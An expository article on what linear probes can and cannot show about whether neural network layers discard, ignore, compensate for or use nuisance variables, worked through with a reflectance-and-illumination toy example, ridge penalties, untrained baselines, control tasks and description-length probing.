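# Whether linear probes can tell discarded nuisance features from retained ones in neural networks

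## What does it mean for a network to be invariant to a nuisance variable?

A neural network is invariant to a property of its input if changing only that property leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, a classifier that is invariant to lighting gives a cup the same label at noon and at dusk. "Behaviour" can mean either the network's final output or everything it computes along the way, and the output may stay the same while the internal activity still varies with the lighting. Changing the lighting and comparing the outputs is enough to test the first kind of invariance. Internal activity is harder to interpret, and researchers often study it with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property such as lighting from that activity. How much a probe can establish depends on which kind of invariance is in question.

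### Layers, nuisance variables and probes

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The results are called activations, and the vector of a layer's activations for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Training adjusts the weights so that the last layer's output matches the correct answers (in a classifier, the labels), but it doesn't directly constrain what the layers in between contain.

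A nuisance variable is a property of the input that varies but should not affect the answer, such as lighting in object recognition. Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the task. Brightness is a nuisance when naming a cup, but it is essential for setting a camera's exposure. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses a stricter definition, in which a nuisance affects the data but is statistically independent of the label. This definition suits the paper's theorems but excludes the troublesome cases where the nuisance and the label are correlated. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) includes any variable that ought not to influence the prediction, even if it is correlated with the label. This broader definition better fits photographs in which water birds mostly appear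 on water. The background in these photographs is a spurious cue, a nuisance that correlates with the correct label in the training data. The bird is the core feature, the property that defines the label.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the probe as a general tool for inspecting networks. The experimenter freezes the network, runs many inputs through it, and records the activation vector h at one layer. The experimenter then trains only W and b in a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. In the paper's main experiments, the probes predicted the network's own classes. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. The method works with any set of labels, so a probe trained on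 lighting labels can test for a nuisance variable.

A variable is decodable from a representation when a stated kind of probe predicts it better than chance on held-out data. The kind of probe must be stated because probes differ in what information they can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. A printout of the picture's raw data holds more information than the ordinary image, but only the image would help a person in the savannah. A linear probe likewise detects only what a weighted sum can extract, which may be much less than the representation contains. A good score may also have little to do with training. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Researchers therefore usually compare a probe's score with an untrained baseline, the score of the same probe on the same architecture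 with random weights.

### The answer and the representation

Output invariance means that a network's output does not change when only the nuisance variable changes. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) splits a network into a feature extractor and a classifier that takes the extracted features as input. If the features are exactly invariant, the output must be too, because the classifier receives the same vector both times. But the output can be invariant even when the features are not.

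Kvinge and colleagues also observed this gap, in an extreme form, when they rotated images in steps of 45 degrees. The features of networks with random weights varied far more under rotation than those of trained networks, yet their output probabilities varied less. They suggest this is probably because an untrained network's output is insensitive to its input altogether. Output invariance alone is therefore easy to achieve, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly invariant. Anselmi, Patel and Rosasco (2020), in *Neurally plausible mechanisms for learning selective and invariant representations*, require selectivity as well as invariance, so that inputs that differ only by the nuisance map to the same value and inputs that differ in other ways map to different values.

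### Three versions of an invariant representation

"Invariant" has at least three meanings in the literature, even for a single layer. Here, h is the representation, n is the nuisance and y is the label.

Counterfactual invariance requires that h stay the same when only n changes in a scene. Veitch and colleagues state this condition for a network's predictions, and the same condition applies to a layer. It concerns individual inputs. For example, h must be the same for a particular cup under one lamp as for that cup under another.

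Independence is a condition on the whole population of inputs. It requires h to have the same distribution at every value of n, so that h contains no information about n. Achille and Soatto define an invariant representation this way and write the condition as I(h; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another.

Independence given the label requires that h contain no information about the background within each class, both among pictures of water birds and among pictures of land birds.

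Binary variables are enough to show that these conditions differ. In the table, u and t are properties of the scene other than the label, and ⊕ is addition modulo 2, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

| Representation and data | Unchanged when only n changes? | Independent of n? | Independent of n given y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = u ⊕ n; u, n and y are separate fair coin flips | no | yes | yes |
| h = y ⊕ n; y and n are separate fair coin flips | no | yes | no |
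| h = y; y and n agree in 90% of the data | yes | no | yes |
| h = t; t and n agree in 90% of the data, within each class too | yes | no | no |

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives the example h = u ⊕ n in different notation. Whatever the value of n, h is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so h satisfies both independence conditions, but switching n in any particular scene always flips h. Conversely, when h = y, the representation contains only the label, and changing the background would not change it. But because label and background mostly agree in the data, anyone who knows h can guess the background with 90% accuracy.

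Fawkes and Evans prove that independence from n does not make a variable likely to be counterfactually invariant. For a binary variable that takes each value half the time regardless of n, the probability that it stays the same when n switches can be anything from 0 to 1 across the causal models that fit the observed data. More generally, no set of independence conditions bounds that probability. A counterfactually invariant variable is, however, independent of n once one adjusts for whatever else links the two in the data. Veitch and colleagues show that the form of independence to expect depends on the causal structure. If the label helps to produce the input, as a reviewer's rating shapes the text of the review, a counterfactually invariant predictor is independent of the nuisance given the label. If the input produces the label, and an outside common cause links label and nuisance, the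 predictor is independent of the nuisance without conditioning on the label. These two conditions are generally incompatible, so a method that enforces the wrong one may discard more than it needs to or fail to encourage invariance at all.

Of the three, only counterfactual invariance matches the ordinary idea of a network throwing information away. A layer discards a nuisance when its representation does not change with the nuisance. No decoder can then recover the nuisance from that layer, provided the test data vary it independently of everything else. Otherwise, a decoder could predict a nuisance correlated with y from h = y, and the layer would wrongly count as failing to discard it. A layer retains a nuisance when its representation still encodes it, linearly or not. The case h = u ⊕ n fits neither definition, because h changes with n but n cannot be recovered from h without knowing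 u.

### A surface and a white wall

The distinctions are easier to keep apart in a case small enough to compute by hand. The light that reaches the eye or a camera from a matte surface is the product of the surface's reflectance (the share of light it sends back) and the illumination falling on it. As McCourt, Blakeslee and Padmanabhan (2013), in *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination*, point out, vision has access only to this product, and innumerable pairs of reflectance and illumination give the same one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

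a = s + n

where a is the light from the surface, s its reflectance and n the illumination, all in log units. The task is to report s, which makes n the nuisance. From a alone the task is impossible. Now put a perfectly white wall beside the surface, under the same light. Its reflectance is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and so the light from the wall is b = n. Subtracting gives a − b = s.

With base-10 logarithms, a surface that reflects 10% of the light has s = −1. Under 1,000 units of illumination, n = 3, so a = 2 and b = 3. If the light dims to 100 units, a = 1 and b = 2. The difference a − b is −1 in both cases.

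The table describes four networks that all receive a and b. In each, one layer holds the vector shown, and the next step, called the reader, computes the output as a weighted sum of that vector's entries.

| Network | Layer | Weights of the reader | Output | Status of n at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | (s) | (1) | s | discarded |
| Ignoring | (s, n) | (1, 0) | s | retained, ignored |
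| Compensating | (s + n, n) | (1, −1) | s | retained, compensated |
| Cue-using | (s, n) | (1, 0.2) | s + 0.2n | retained, used as a cue |

The discarding, ignoring and compensating networks give the same correct output for every surface in every light, so testing their answers on such scenes cannot distinguish them. When the light dims, the discarding network's layer stays at (−1). The ignoring network's layer changes from (−1, 3) to (−1, 2), but later computation gives the second number zero weight. The compensating network's layer changes from (2, 3) to (1, 2), and later computation subtracts the second number from the first, so the changes cancel. A network ignores a nuisance when a layer retains it but the later computation that produces the answer does not use it. A network compensates for a nuisance when later computation uses the retained nuisance to cancel its effect. Discounting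 means either ignoring or compensating.

The ignoring and compensating networks also differ in geometry. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) distinguishes information that a representation discards from information that it keeps in factorized or entangled form, and provides scores for the degree of factorization in real networks. In the layer (s, n), reflectance and illumination move the vector along perpendicular axes, so n is factorized. In the layer (s + n, n), a change in illumination changes both numbers and moves the vector along a diagonal that overlaps the reflectance direction, so n is entangled with s. A network can still use a factorized variable. The cue-using network has exactly the same layer as the ignoring one and differs only in its reader.

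Only the cue-using network gives a wrong answer. Its reflectance estimate drops from about 40% to about 25% when the light dims, although the surface is the same. Adding a constant to the output could correct the average error, but the estimate would still change with the light. Training can produce this dependence if lighter surfaces tended to appear in brighter light and the layer's value for s is noisy, because illumination is then extra evidence about reflectance. In that setting, illumination (n) is a spurious cue and reflectance (s) is the core feature.

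Psychologists measure this kind of drift with the Thouless ratio, which is 1 when judgements of reflectance are unaffected by the illumination and 0 when they simply follow the amount of light coming from the surface. For an output of the form s + kn, the ratio is 1 − k, or 0.8 for the cue-using network. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, measured an average of 0.79 for a network trained on computer-rendered scenes. Human observers given the same images averaged 0.32 (0.38 in the article's comparison with the network). A ratio of 0.79 does not by itself show that the network treats illumination as evidence about reflectance, because incomplete compensation, with weights (1, −0.8) on the layer (s + n, n), also produces s + 0.2n.

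Telling such cases apart requires intervening on the layer. Erasure edits a representation with the aim of removing all linearly decodable information about a variable. Activation patching replaces part of a representation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. Patching n changes the output of the compensating network but not that of the ignoring network. This difference depends on which parts are patched, because (s + n, n) and (s, n) are the same information in different coordinates, and the two readers compute the same function. We can therefore say that a network "ignored" or "compensated" for n only relative to the neurons, channels or directions we have chosen to treat as separate.

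The example is also special because n cancels exactly, so a − b does not depend on n even though a and b both do. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those whose inputs the nuisance does not affect. The example is an exception because the same light multiplies both reflectances. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* describes the ratio of light from two surfaces, which is a − b in log units, as the basis of the oldest account of how people judge reflectance, but notes that this account fails in natural three-dimensional scenes. Real networks will probably cancel nuisances only approximately, at best.

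### Every verdict belongs to a layer

All four networks receive the pair (a, b), which is (s + n, n), as input, and the compensating network still holds this pair at the layer in the table. Any network that gets the answer right has to subtract b from a somewhere, and the discarding network has already done this by that layer. So a single deep network might hold (s + n, n) at layer 3 and only s at layer 10. The nuisance is then compensated at layer 3 and discarded at layer 10, so a claim that "the network discards illumination" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

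If each layer depends only on the one before it, no later layer can contain more information about the nuisance than an earlier one, so once a layer has discarded the nuisance, later layers cannot recover it. Achille and Soatto show that if a representation preserves everything the input reveals about the label, its information about the nuisance is at most its information about the input minus the information that input and label share. If it holds five bits about the image and the label accounts for three, at most two can concern the nuisance. Narrow layers and noise during training reduce that surplus, which puts some pressure on a network to discard the nuisance, whereas training for accuracy alone does not. In *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, Soatto (2008) observes that eliminating a nuisance in advance, rather than handling it at decision time, can at best leave the expected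 error unchanged, so its advantage is that it leaves less work for later.

Skip connections carry activations past one or more layers. The network that Flachot and colleagues trained sends the output of every early layer both to the next layer and directly to the later stages that estimate reflectance and illumination. In such a network, a middle layer could lose the illumination entirely while the later stages still receive it from an earlier layer.

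Measurements of how invariance varies with depth do not all agree. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that deep networks learn invariances gradually, layer by layer. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes earlier work with rotated, rescaled and flipped images in which invariance peaked in the middle layers. Measured invariance can fall in later layers even though those layers cannot add information about the nuisance. These measures usually track how far the representation moves when the nuisance changes, and a later layer can amplify a small remainder. For example, a layer holding (s, 0.01n) barely responds to the light. If the next layer multiplies the second number by 100, it responds strongly, with no new information about n.

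### What depends on the difference

For a new task, the layer that matters is the one the new reader takes its input from. Kvinge and colleagues single out transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network's features for another purpose, as the setting where invariant features count, because the new task inherits them. Invariance to illumination helps if illumination is still a nuisance, but it does harm if the new task is to estimate the time of day, which the layer (s) cannot support. The layers (s, n) and (s + n, n) support both tasks, but a new reader trained on a few examples in which light and label happen to agree can pick up n as a spurious cue. This cannot happen with (s) unless reflectance itself is correlated with the light. Entanglement can also make the new task harder to learn. In a simulation by Lindsey and Issa, moving two variables from perpendicular to overlapping directions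 made a linear classifier much worse when it had few noisy training samples.

Robustness depends less on what the layer stores than one might expect. Veitch and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the causal structure, that the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data remains the best such predictor when only the spurious association changes. The theorem concerns outputs, so it applies equally to the discarding, ignoring and compensating networks, provided they aren't retrained. It doesn't cover the cue-using network, whose extra term makes it less accurate once lighter surfaces start to appear in dimmer light. The other three can still fail if the illumination estimate is wrong. If the wall is really grey and reflects half the light, then b is too low by 0.3 and all three report twice the true reflectance, including the discarding network, which performed the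 same subtraction earlier. Flachot and colleagues saw this type of error when they removed the shadows from the floor of their scenes. Their network then assigned roughly equal illumination to a shaded patch and a brightly lit one, and a much higher reflectance to the lit patch. An error that arises inside the layer affects the networks differently, because noise in the stored value of n changes the compensating network's answer but not the ignoring network's.

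For privacy, the danger is that someone else can decode the nuisance. Suppose a hospital shares a diagnostic network's activations instead of the scans, and the nuisance is the patient's age. If the network ignores or compensates for age, the diagnosis stays steady, but anyone who trains a decoder on the shared activations can still recover age. Discarding age prevents this recovery. However, if the disease is more common in older patients, the activations still allow a better-than-chance guess, as h = y did with the background. Ruling out such guesses would require the activations to be independent of age, which is impossible if they encode the diagnosis accurately and diagnosis and age are correlated.

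## What does a successful linear probe show?

If a linear probe predicts a nuisance from a layer's activations on new images, the layer retains that nuisance, as long as the nuisance varies independently of everything else in those images. A good score doesn't show how the network uses the nuisance, how much of the layer's activity the nuisance accounts for, or whether training had anything to do with the layer retaining it.

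### Fitting the probe

Alain and Bengio fit the probe softmax(Wh + b) by choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

When the nuisance is continuous, such as illumination, researchers usually use linear regression instead. The probe predicts the nuisance as w·h + b, with w and b chosen to minimise the mean squared error. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the nuisance. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the mean.

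Layers are often too large to probe whole. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million activations each, and with that many inputs a probe could fit even random labels. Alain and Bengio suggest using a fixed random subset of the activations, or averaging each channel over the image. The choice matters for lighting, because averaging over the image preserves overall brightness but can erase the difference between light from the left and from the right.

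### Ignored and compensated nuisances get the same score

Suppose one layer holds h and another holds h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector. Take any probe on h, with weights W and offset b, and build a probe on h′ with W′ = WA⁻¹ and b′ = b − WA⁻¹c. Then

W′h′ + b′ = WA⁻¹(Ah + c) + b − WA⁻¹c = Wh + b

The two probes make the same prediction for every input. Since A is invertible, the construction also works in reverse, so linear probes on the two layers can make the same set of predictions. The best-fitting predictions, and their accuracy on held-out data, are therefore the same for both layers. This holds for any unregularised probe (one with no penalty on the size of its weights) if only one set of predictions fits the training data best. With more activations than training examples, many probes fit perfectly, and the one the software returns can depend on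 the coordinates.

The layers of the ignoring and compensating networks are related in this way. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns (s, n) into (s + n, n). A probe for illumination uses weights (0, 1) on either layer. A probe for reflectance uses (1, 0) on (s, n) and (1, −1) on (s + n, n). Both probes reach R² = 1 on both layers, so comparing their scores cannot distinguish an ignored nuisance from a compensated one, or a factorized nuisance from an entangled one.

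The probe's weights are no more help than its score. On (s + n, n), the reflectance probe's weights (1, −1) happen to match the weights of the compensating network's reader. But the probe would have the same weights if the reader used (1, −0.8) and cancelled only part of the illumination, because fitting the probe doesn't involve the reader.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give a reason to think that linear probes reveal more than this. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, parts of the network pass information to each other largely through linear maps. Saurez and colleagues prove that a feature read through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context. They also trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The output stage was about 95% accurate,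 while a linear probe on the same hidden states was only about 20% accurate, so without a linear reader the network did not have to store the answer linearly.

The theorem shows only that a linear probe can find any feature that later computation reads linearly. Later computation need not read everything a probe can find. In the ignoring network, for example, a probe can find n, but the reader gives it zero weight. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt accepts that probing doesn't show use, but defends it because people adapt trained networks to new tasks, so it is worth knowing what a new reader could extract, whatever the original one does.

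### A tiny trace can score perfectly

Suppose a layer holds (s, εn), where n is illumination, s and n are independent with variance 1, and ε is a small positive number. An unregularised linear probe for n gives the second entry a weight of 1/ε and reaches R² = 1, however small ε is. At ε = 0.01, illumination accounts for only about 0.01% of the layer's variance.

Most researchers add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by making the probe minimise the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. In this example, s gets zero weight and the second entry gets weight ε/(ε² + λ), so the prediction is kn with k = ε²/(ε² + λ), and R² = 1 − (1 − k)². With λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, k is 1/11 and R² is about 0.17.

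| Size of n in the layer (ε) | R², no penalty | R², λ = 0.00001 | R², λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

With the same layer and data, changing the penalty strength can change a probe's result from "perfectly decodable" to "barely decodable". Some software adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors instead of their mean, so the same nominal setting has less effect as the dataset grows.

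In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and an untrained copy with random weights for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. Features of the untrained networks in their study had 14 to 29 times less total variance than those of the trained ones, so a fixed penalty affected them more. With the fixed penalty, the untrained copy scored 0.33 and the trained network 0.88. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that predicts best on data left out of the fit, the scores were 0.66 and 0.91, so more than half of the original gap came from the fixed penalty.

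A common precaution is to rescale every activation to variance 1 before fitting. This works for (s, εn), which becomes (s, n), but it fails when the trace of n is spread over several activations. In the layer (s + εn, s − εn), both entries already have variance close to 1, so rescaling changes almost nothing, and with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 the probe still scores only about 0.31. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation works better, because in these noise-free examples it would select the smallest penalty tried and the probe would find n.

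Cross-validation shows whether the nuisance is decodable, but not how prominent it is. A ridge probe with penalty λ has the same weights as an unregularised probe trained on the layer with random noise of variance λ added to every activation. Plotting the score against λ therefore shows how much noise can be added to the activations while the nuisance remains recoverable. Reverse predictivity, which predicts the activations from the nuisance, measures prominence more directly.

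### Untrained networks decode well too

Even a perfect score with a sensible penalty may owe nothing to training. Kutluozen and colleagues make this precise with a proposition from the theory of random features. Let ψ(x; ω) be a feature of the input x with randomly drawn settings ω, never larger than K in size. Suppose the variable to decode, z(x), equals the average of β(ω)ψ(x; ω) over all possible settings, where β is some weighting function whose mean square is at most B². Now draw d features at random and average β(ω)ψ(x; ω) over those alone. The result is a linear readout of the d features. Its expected value is z(x), and its expected squared error is at most K²B²/d, because independent errors average out. It follows that a linear readout with mean squared error of at most τ exists with probability at least 1 − δ once

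d ≥ K²B²/(τδ)

With K = 1 and B = 2, for example, 800 random features are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 90% probability. Variables that change smoothly with the input tend to need only a small B, and overall brightness is about as smooth as a variable can be because it is a plain average of pixel values.

Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation to see how wide a network has to be in practice. They drew pairs of coordinates, passed them through 256 random cosine waves, and fed the result to a two-layer network. When the network had random weights, a probe recovered the coordinates with an R² close to 1 once the layers were about 100 units wide. By that width, it did as well as a probe on a network trained to output the coordinates.

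Real networks are less uniform. The table gives their scores for the twelve position coordinates in the drawn scenes, with penalties chosen by cross-validation. Position is a typical nuisance in object recognition. CLIP is trained to match images with captions.

| Input to the probe | Length of the vector | R², trained | R², random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
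| DINOv3, base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DINOv3, large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 768 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Pixels of the image, shrunk to 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.995 | – |

Linear probes on the untrained DINOv3 networks do better as the networks get wider, as expected from the proposition, although depth can change along with width. In ResNet-50, probes do slightly better with random weights than with trained ones. Probes on the pixels of shrunken images do better than those on any network in the table, so an R² of 0.9 for position doesn't even show that the network has made position easier to read than it was in the image. Probes on untrained networks can also decode shape and colour well.

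The untrained baseline is the right comparison for claims about the effect of training. DINOv3's lead over its untrained copy is evidence that training made position easier to read linearly. But a network can retain a feature without beating the baseline. If a probe can read the lighting from an untrained network, that network retains the lighting, and so does a trained network that only matches its score. For a nuisance, a trained score below the baseline is often more interesting, because it suggests that training made the nuisance harder to read linearly. Even then, a network that scores 0.7 against a baseline of 0.9 is far from having discarded the nuisance.

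### Probes that memorise

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on new sentences in the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

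A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference of 26.0 points is its selectivity. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. A suitable amount of weight decay also raised selectivity, but weight decay works like the ridge penalty, and a probe tuned this way for high selectivity may miss a nuisance feature that the layer stores at a small scale.

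To adapt the control task to lighting, an experimenter could photograph each object under many lights and give each object one random "lighting" label that stays the same whatever the actual light. The same objects must appear in the training and test sets. Some researchers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels image by image, but this does not test whether a probe can memorise a label for each object, because no probe can predict a fresh random label on a held-out image better than chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) scores regression probes as 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled targets. With squared error and plenty of data, a probe trained on shuffled targets can only predict the mean, so this score is close to ordinary R².

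*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks that the representation doesn't encode the random labels. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task of Hewitt and Liang's type, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. If a layer clearly encodes the identity of each word, a random tag for each word is easy to learn, so a high control score may reflect the layer as much as the probe.

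Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of learning directly. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

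length = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

The code is short when the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples and long when it must memorise each case. A second version, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. On ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random tags, but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267.

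Description length separates learning from memorising more cleanly than accuracy does, and Voita and Titov found it more stable across probe settings. The linear-map result still applies, though, because the online code depends only on the probe's predictions. An unregularised linear probe therefore gives the same code length for (s, n) and (s + n, n).

### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

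The efforts to restrain probes assume that a simple probe is more informative than a powerful one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. If the aim is to find out how much information a layer h contains about a variable n, the quantity of interest is the mutual information I(h; n) = H(n) − H(n | h), where H(n) is the uncertainty about n and H(n | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's cross-entropy is never below H(n | h), so

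I(h; n) ≥ H(n) − cross-entropy of the probe

The better the probe predicts, the closer this lower bound is to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, and restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

Pimentel and colleagues replace the control task with a control function, which removes something from the representation, such as the context around a word, and measure how much information is lost. For parts of speech, their estimates were higher for the language model BERT than for a context-free control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that randomised control tasks and randomised control functions are equivalent, so the choice between them matters less than the dispute about what probes are for.

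The difficulty with mutual information is that a network can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, in which case its representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction". Hewitt's reply starts from the same point. A hard logic puzzle determines its own solution, so in terms of mutual information the puzzle is worth as much as the solution, but someone who has only the puzzle still has all the work to do. He therefore recommends usable information, which counts only what a chosen family V of probes can extract:

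I_V(h → n) = H_V(n) − H_V(n | h)

Here H_V(n | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach when predicting n from h, and H_V(n) is the lowest it can reach without h. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. A linear probe estimates usable information for the case where V contains only linear classifiers.

For nuisance variables, the right choice of probe depends on the claim. A layer has discarded a nuisance only if no decoder can recover it, so a test for discarding should use the strongest probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, and evaluate it on held-out data. Someone who wants to know whether a new linear classifier could use the background as a spurious cue should use a linear probe, since a stronger one would overstate the risk. Usable information makes the choice of probe explicit, but with linear probes it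 still cannot detect invertible linear changes to the representation.

### When the label gives the nuisance away

All of these methods can go wrong if the nuisance is correlated with something else in the data. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of water birds and land birds, and 95% of the water birds appear on water and 95% of the land birds on land. A probe for the background scores 95% on the layer h = y, which holds only the type of bird. The same probe scores 50% on a balanced test set, in which each type of bird appears equally often on each background.

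Untrained baselines make this error worse. A trained network separates the types of bird better than an untrained one, so it will probably get the higher background score, and training will seem to have taught it about backgrounds. Control tasks don't reveal the error either. If each species gets a random background label, a layer that holds only "water bird" or "land bird" can't identify the species, so control accuracy stays near 50% and selectivity is high, at 45 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property, but this layer encodes only the type of bird. Description length has the same problem, since the bird type alone reduces the number of bits needed to encode 10,000 background labels from 10,000 to about 2,900.

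Balancing the test set exposes the false positive, but the training set needs balancing too, because a probe trained on the original collection can give a false negative. Suppose a second layer holds the type of bird and m, a noisy reading of the background that is correct in 90% of photographs. Trained on the original collection, the best probe gives the bird type a weight of ln 19 ≈ 2.9 and m a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so it predicts the background from the bird type whenever the two disagree. It then scores 50% on balanced photographs, although the layer retains the background.

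| Test for the background | Layer h = y | Layer h = (y, m) |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on the original photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Train on the original, test on balanced photographs | 50% | 50% |
| Train and test on balanced photographs | 50% | 90% |
| Usable information beyond y, original photographs | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |

The last row is for experimenters who have too few unusual photographs to build a balanced set. It comes from conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues developed. The experimenter trains one probe on a baseline, here the bird label, and another on the baseline and the layer together. The improvement in cross-entropy estimates what the layer adds. Knowing the bird leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the background, and adding m reduces this to about 0.17. The gain would not show up in accuracy, because both probes get 95%. When they applied the method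 to ELMo, with its context-free input layer as the baseline, the first layer's advantage over the second in predicting parts of speech shrank by about half.

Another option is to shuffle the nuisance labels within each class, which preserves their correlation with the class but removes their other correlations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains its control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. It scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes beat their controls,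 by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Shuffling labels within each type of bird would identify the case h = y, because its probe would do no better than its control.

Conditioning and shuffling both work only if some birds appear on the unusual background. If every water bird in the collection appeared on water, the label would determine the background, and no analysis of those photographs could distinguish a layer that encodes the bird from one that encodes the background. Balancing by label also leaves other correlations in place. If photographers stand further back when the background is water, a layer that encodes only the bird's apparent size will still predict the background in a balanced set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a stated model,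 layer, feature and dataset. For nuisance variables, the choice of dataset needs particular care. The safest choice is a set of rendered or edited images in which the same bird appears on both backgrounds and nothing else changes.

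## What does a failed linear probe show?

A linear probe may fail to predict a nuisance from a layer because the layer discarded the nuisance, because the layer holds it in a form that no weighted sum of activations can extract, or because the experiment was flawed. The probe's score alone can't distinguish these cases.

### What failure means exactly

Suppose a nuisance n takes a few distinct values, such as light from above and light from below. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor of n beats a constant prediction if and only if the average activation vector is the same at every value of n. A constant prediction ignores the layer and gives every image the same scores. They show that five conditions on a representation h are equivalent:

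1. h linearly guards n, meaning that no other representation would be harder to predict n from with a linear predictor.
2. For every convex loss, the best constant prediction does as well as the best linear one.
3. The mean of h is the same at every value of n.
4. Every activation has zero covariance with every indicator of n (a variable that is 1 when n has a given value and 0 otherwise).
5. Every linear score w·h + b has the same average at every value of n.

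A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average loss of the separate predictions. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy as a function of the scores Wh + b, so the theorem covers the usual probes.

Convexity also explains why equal means are enough. Take any linear predictor and consider only the images with one value of n. Its average loss on them is at least the loss of its average prediction, and because the predictor is linear, its average prediction depends only on the mean of h:

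average loss of Wh + b at n ≥ loss of W E[h | n] + b = loss of W E[h] + b

The last step uses the equality of the means. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs the same scores for every image, so some constant prediction does at least as well as the linear one. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant one, because adding a small weight along the difference between the means reduces the cross-entropy.

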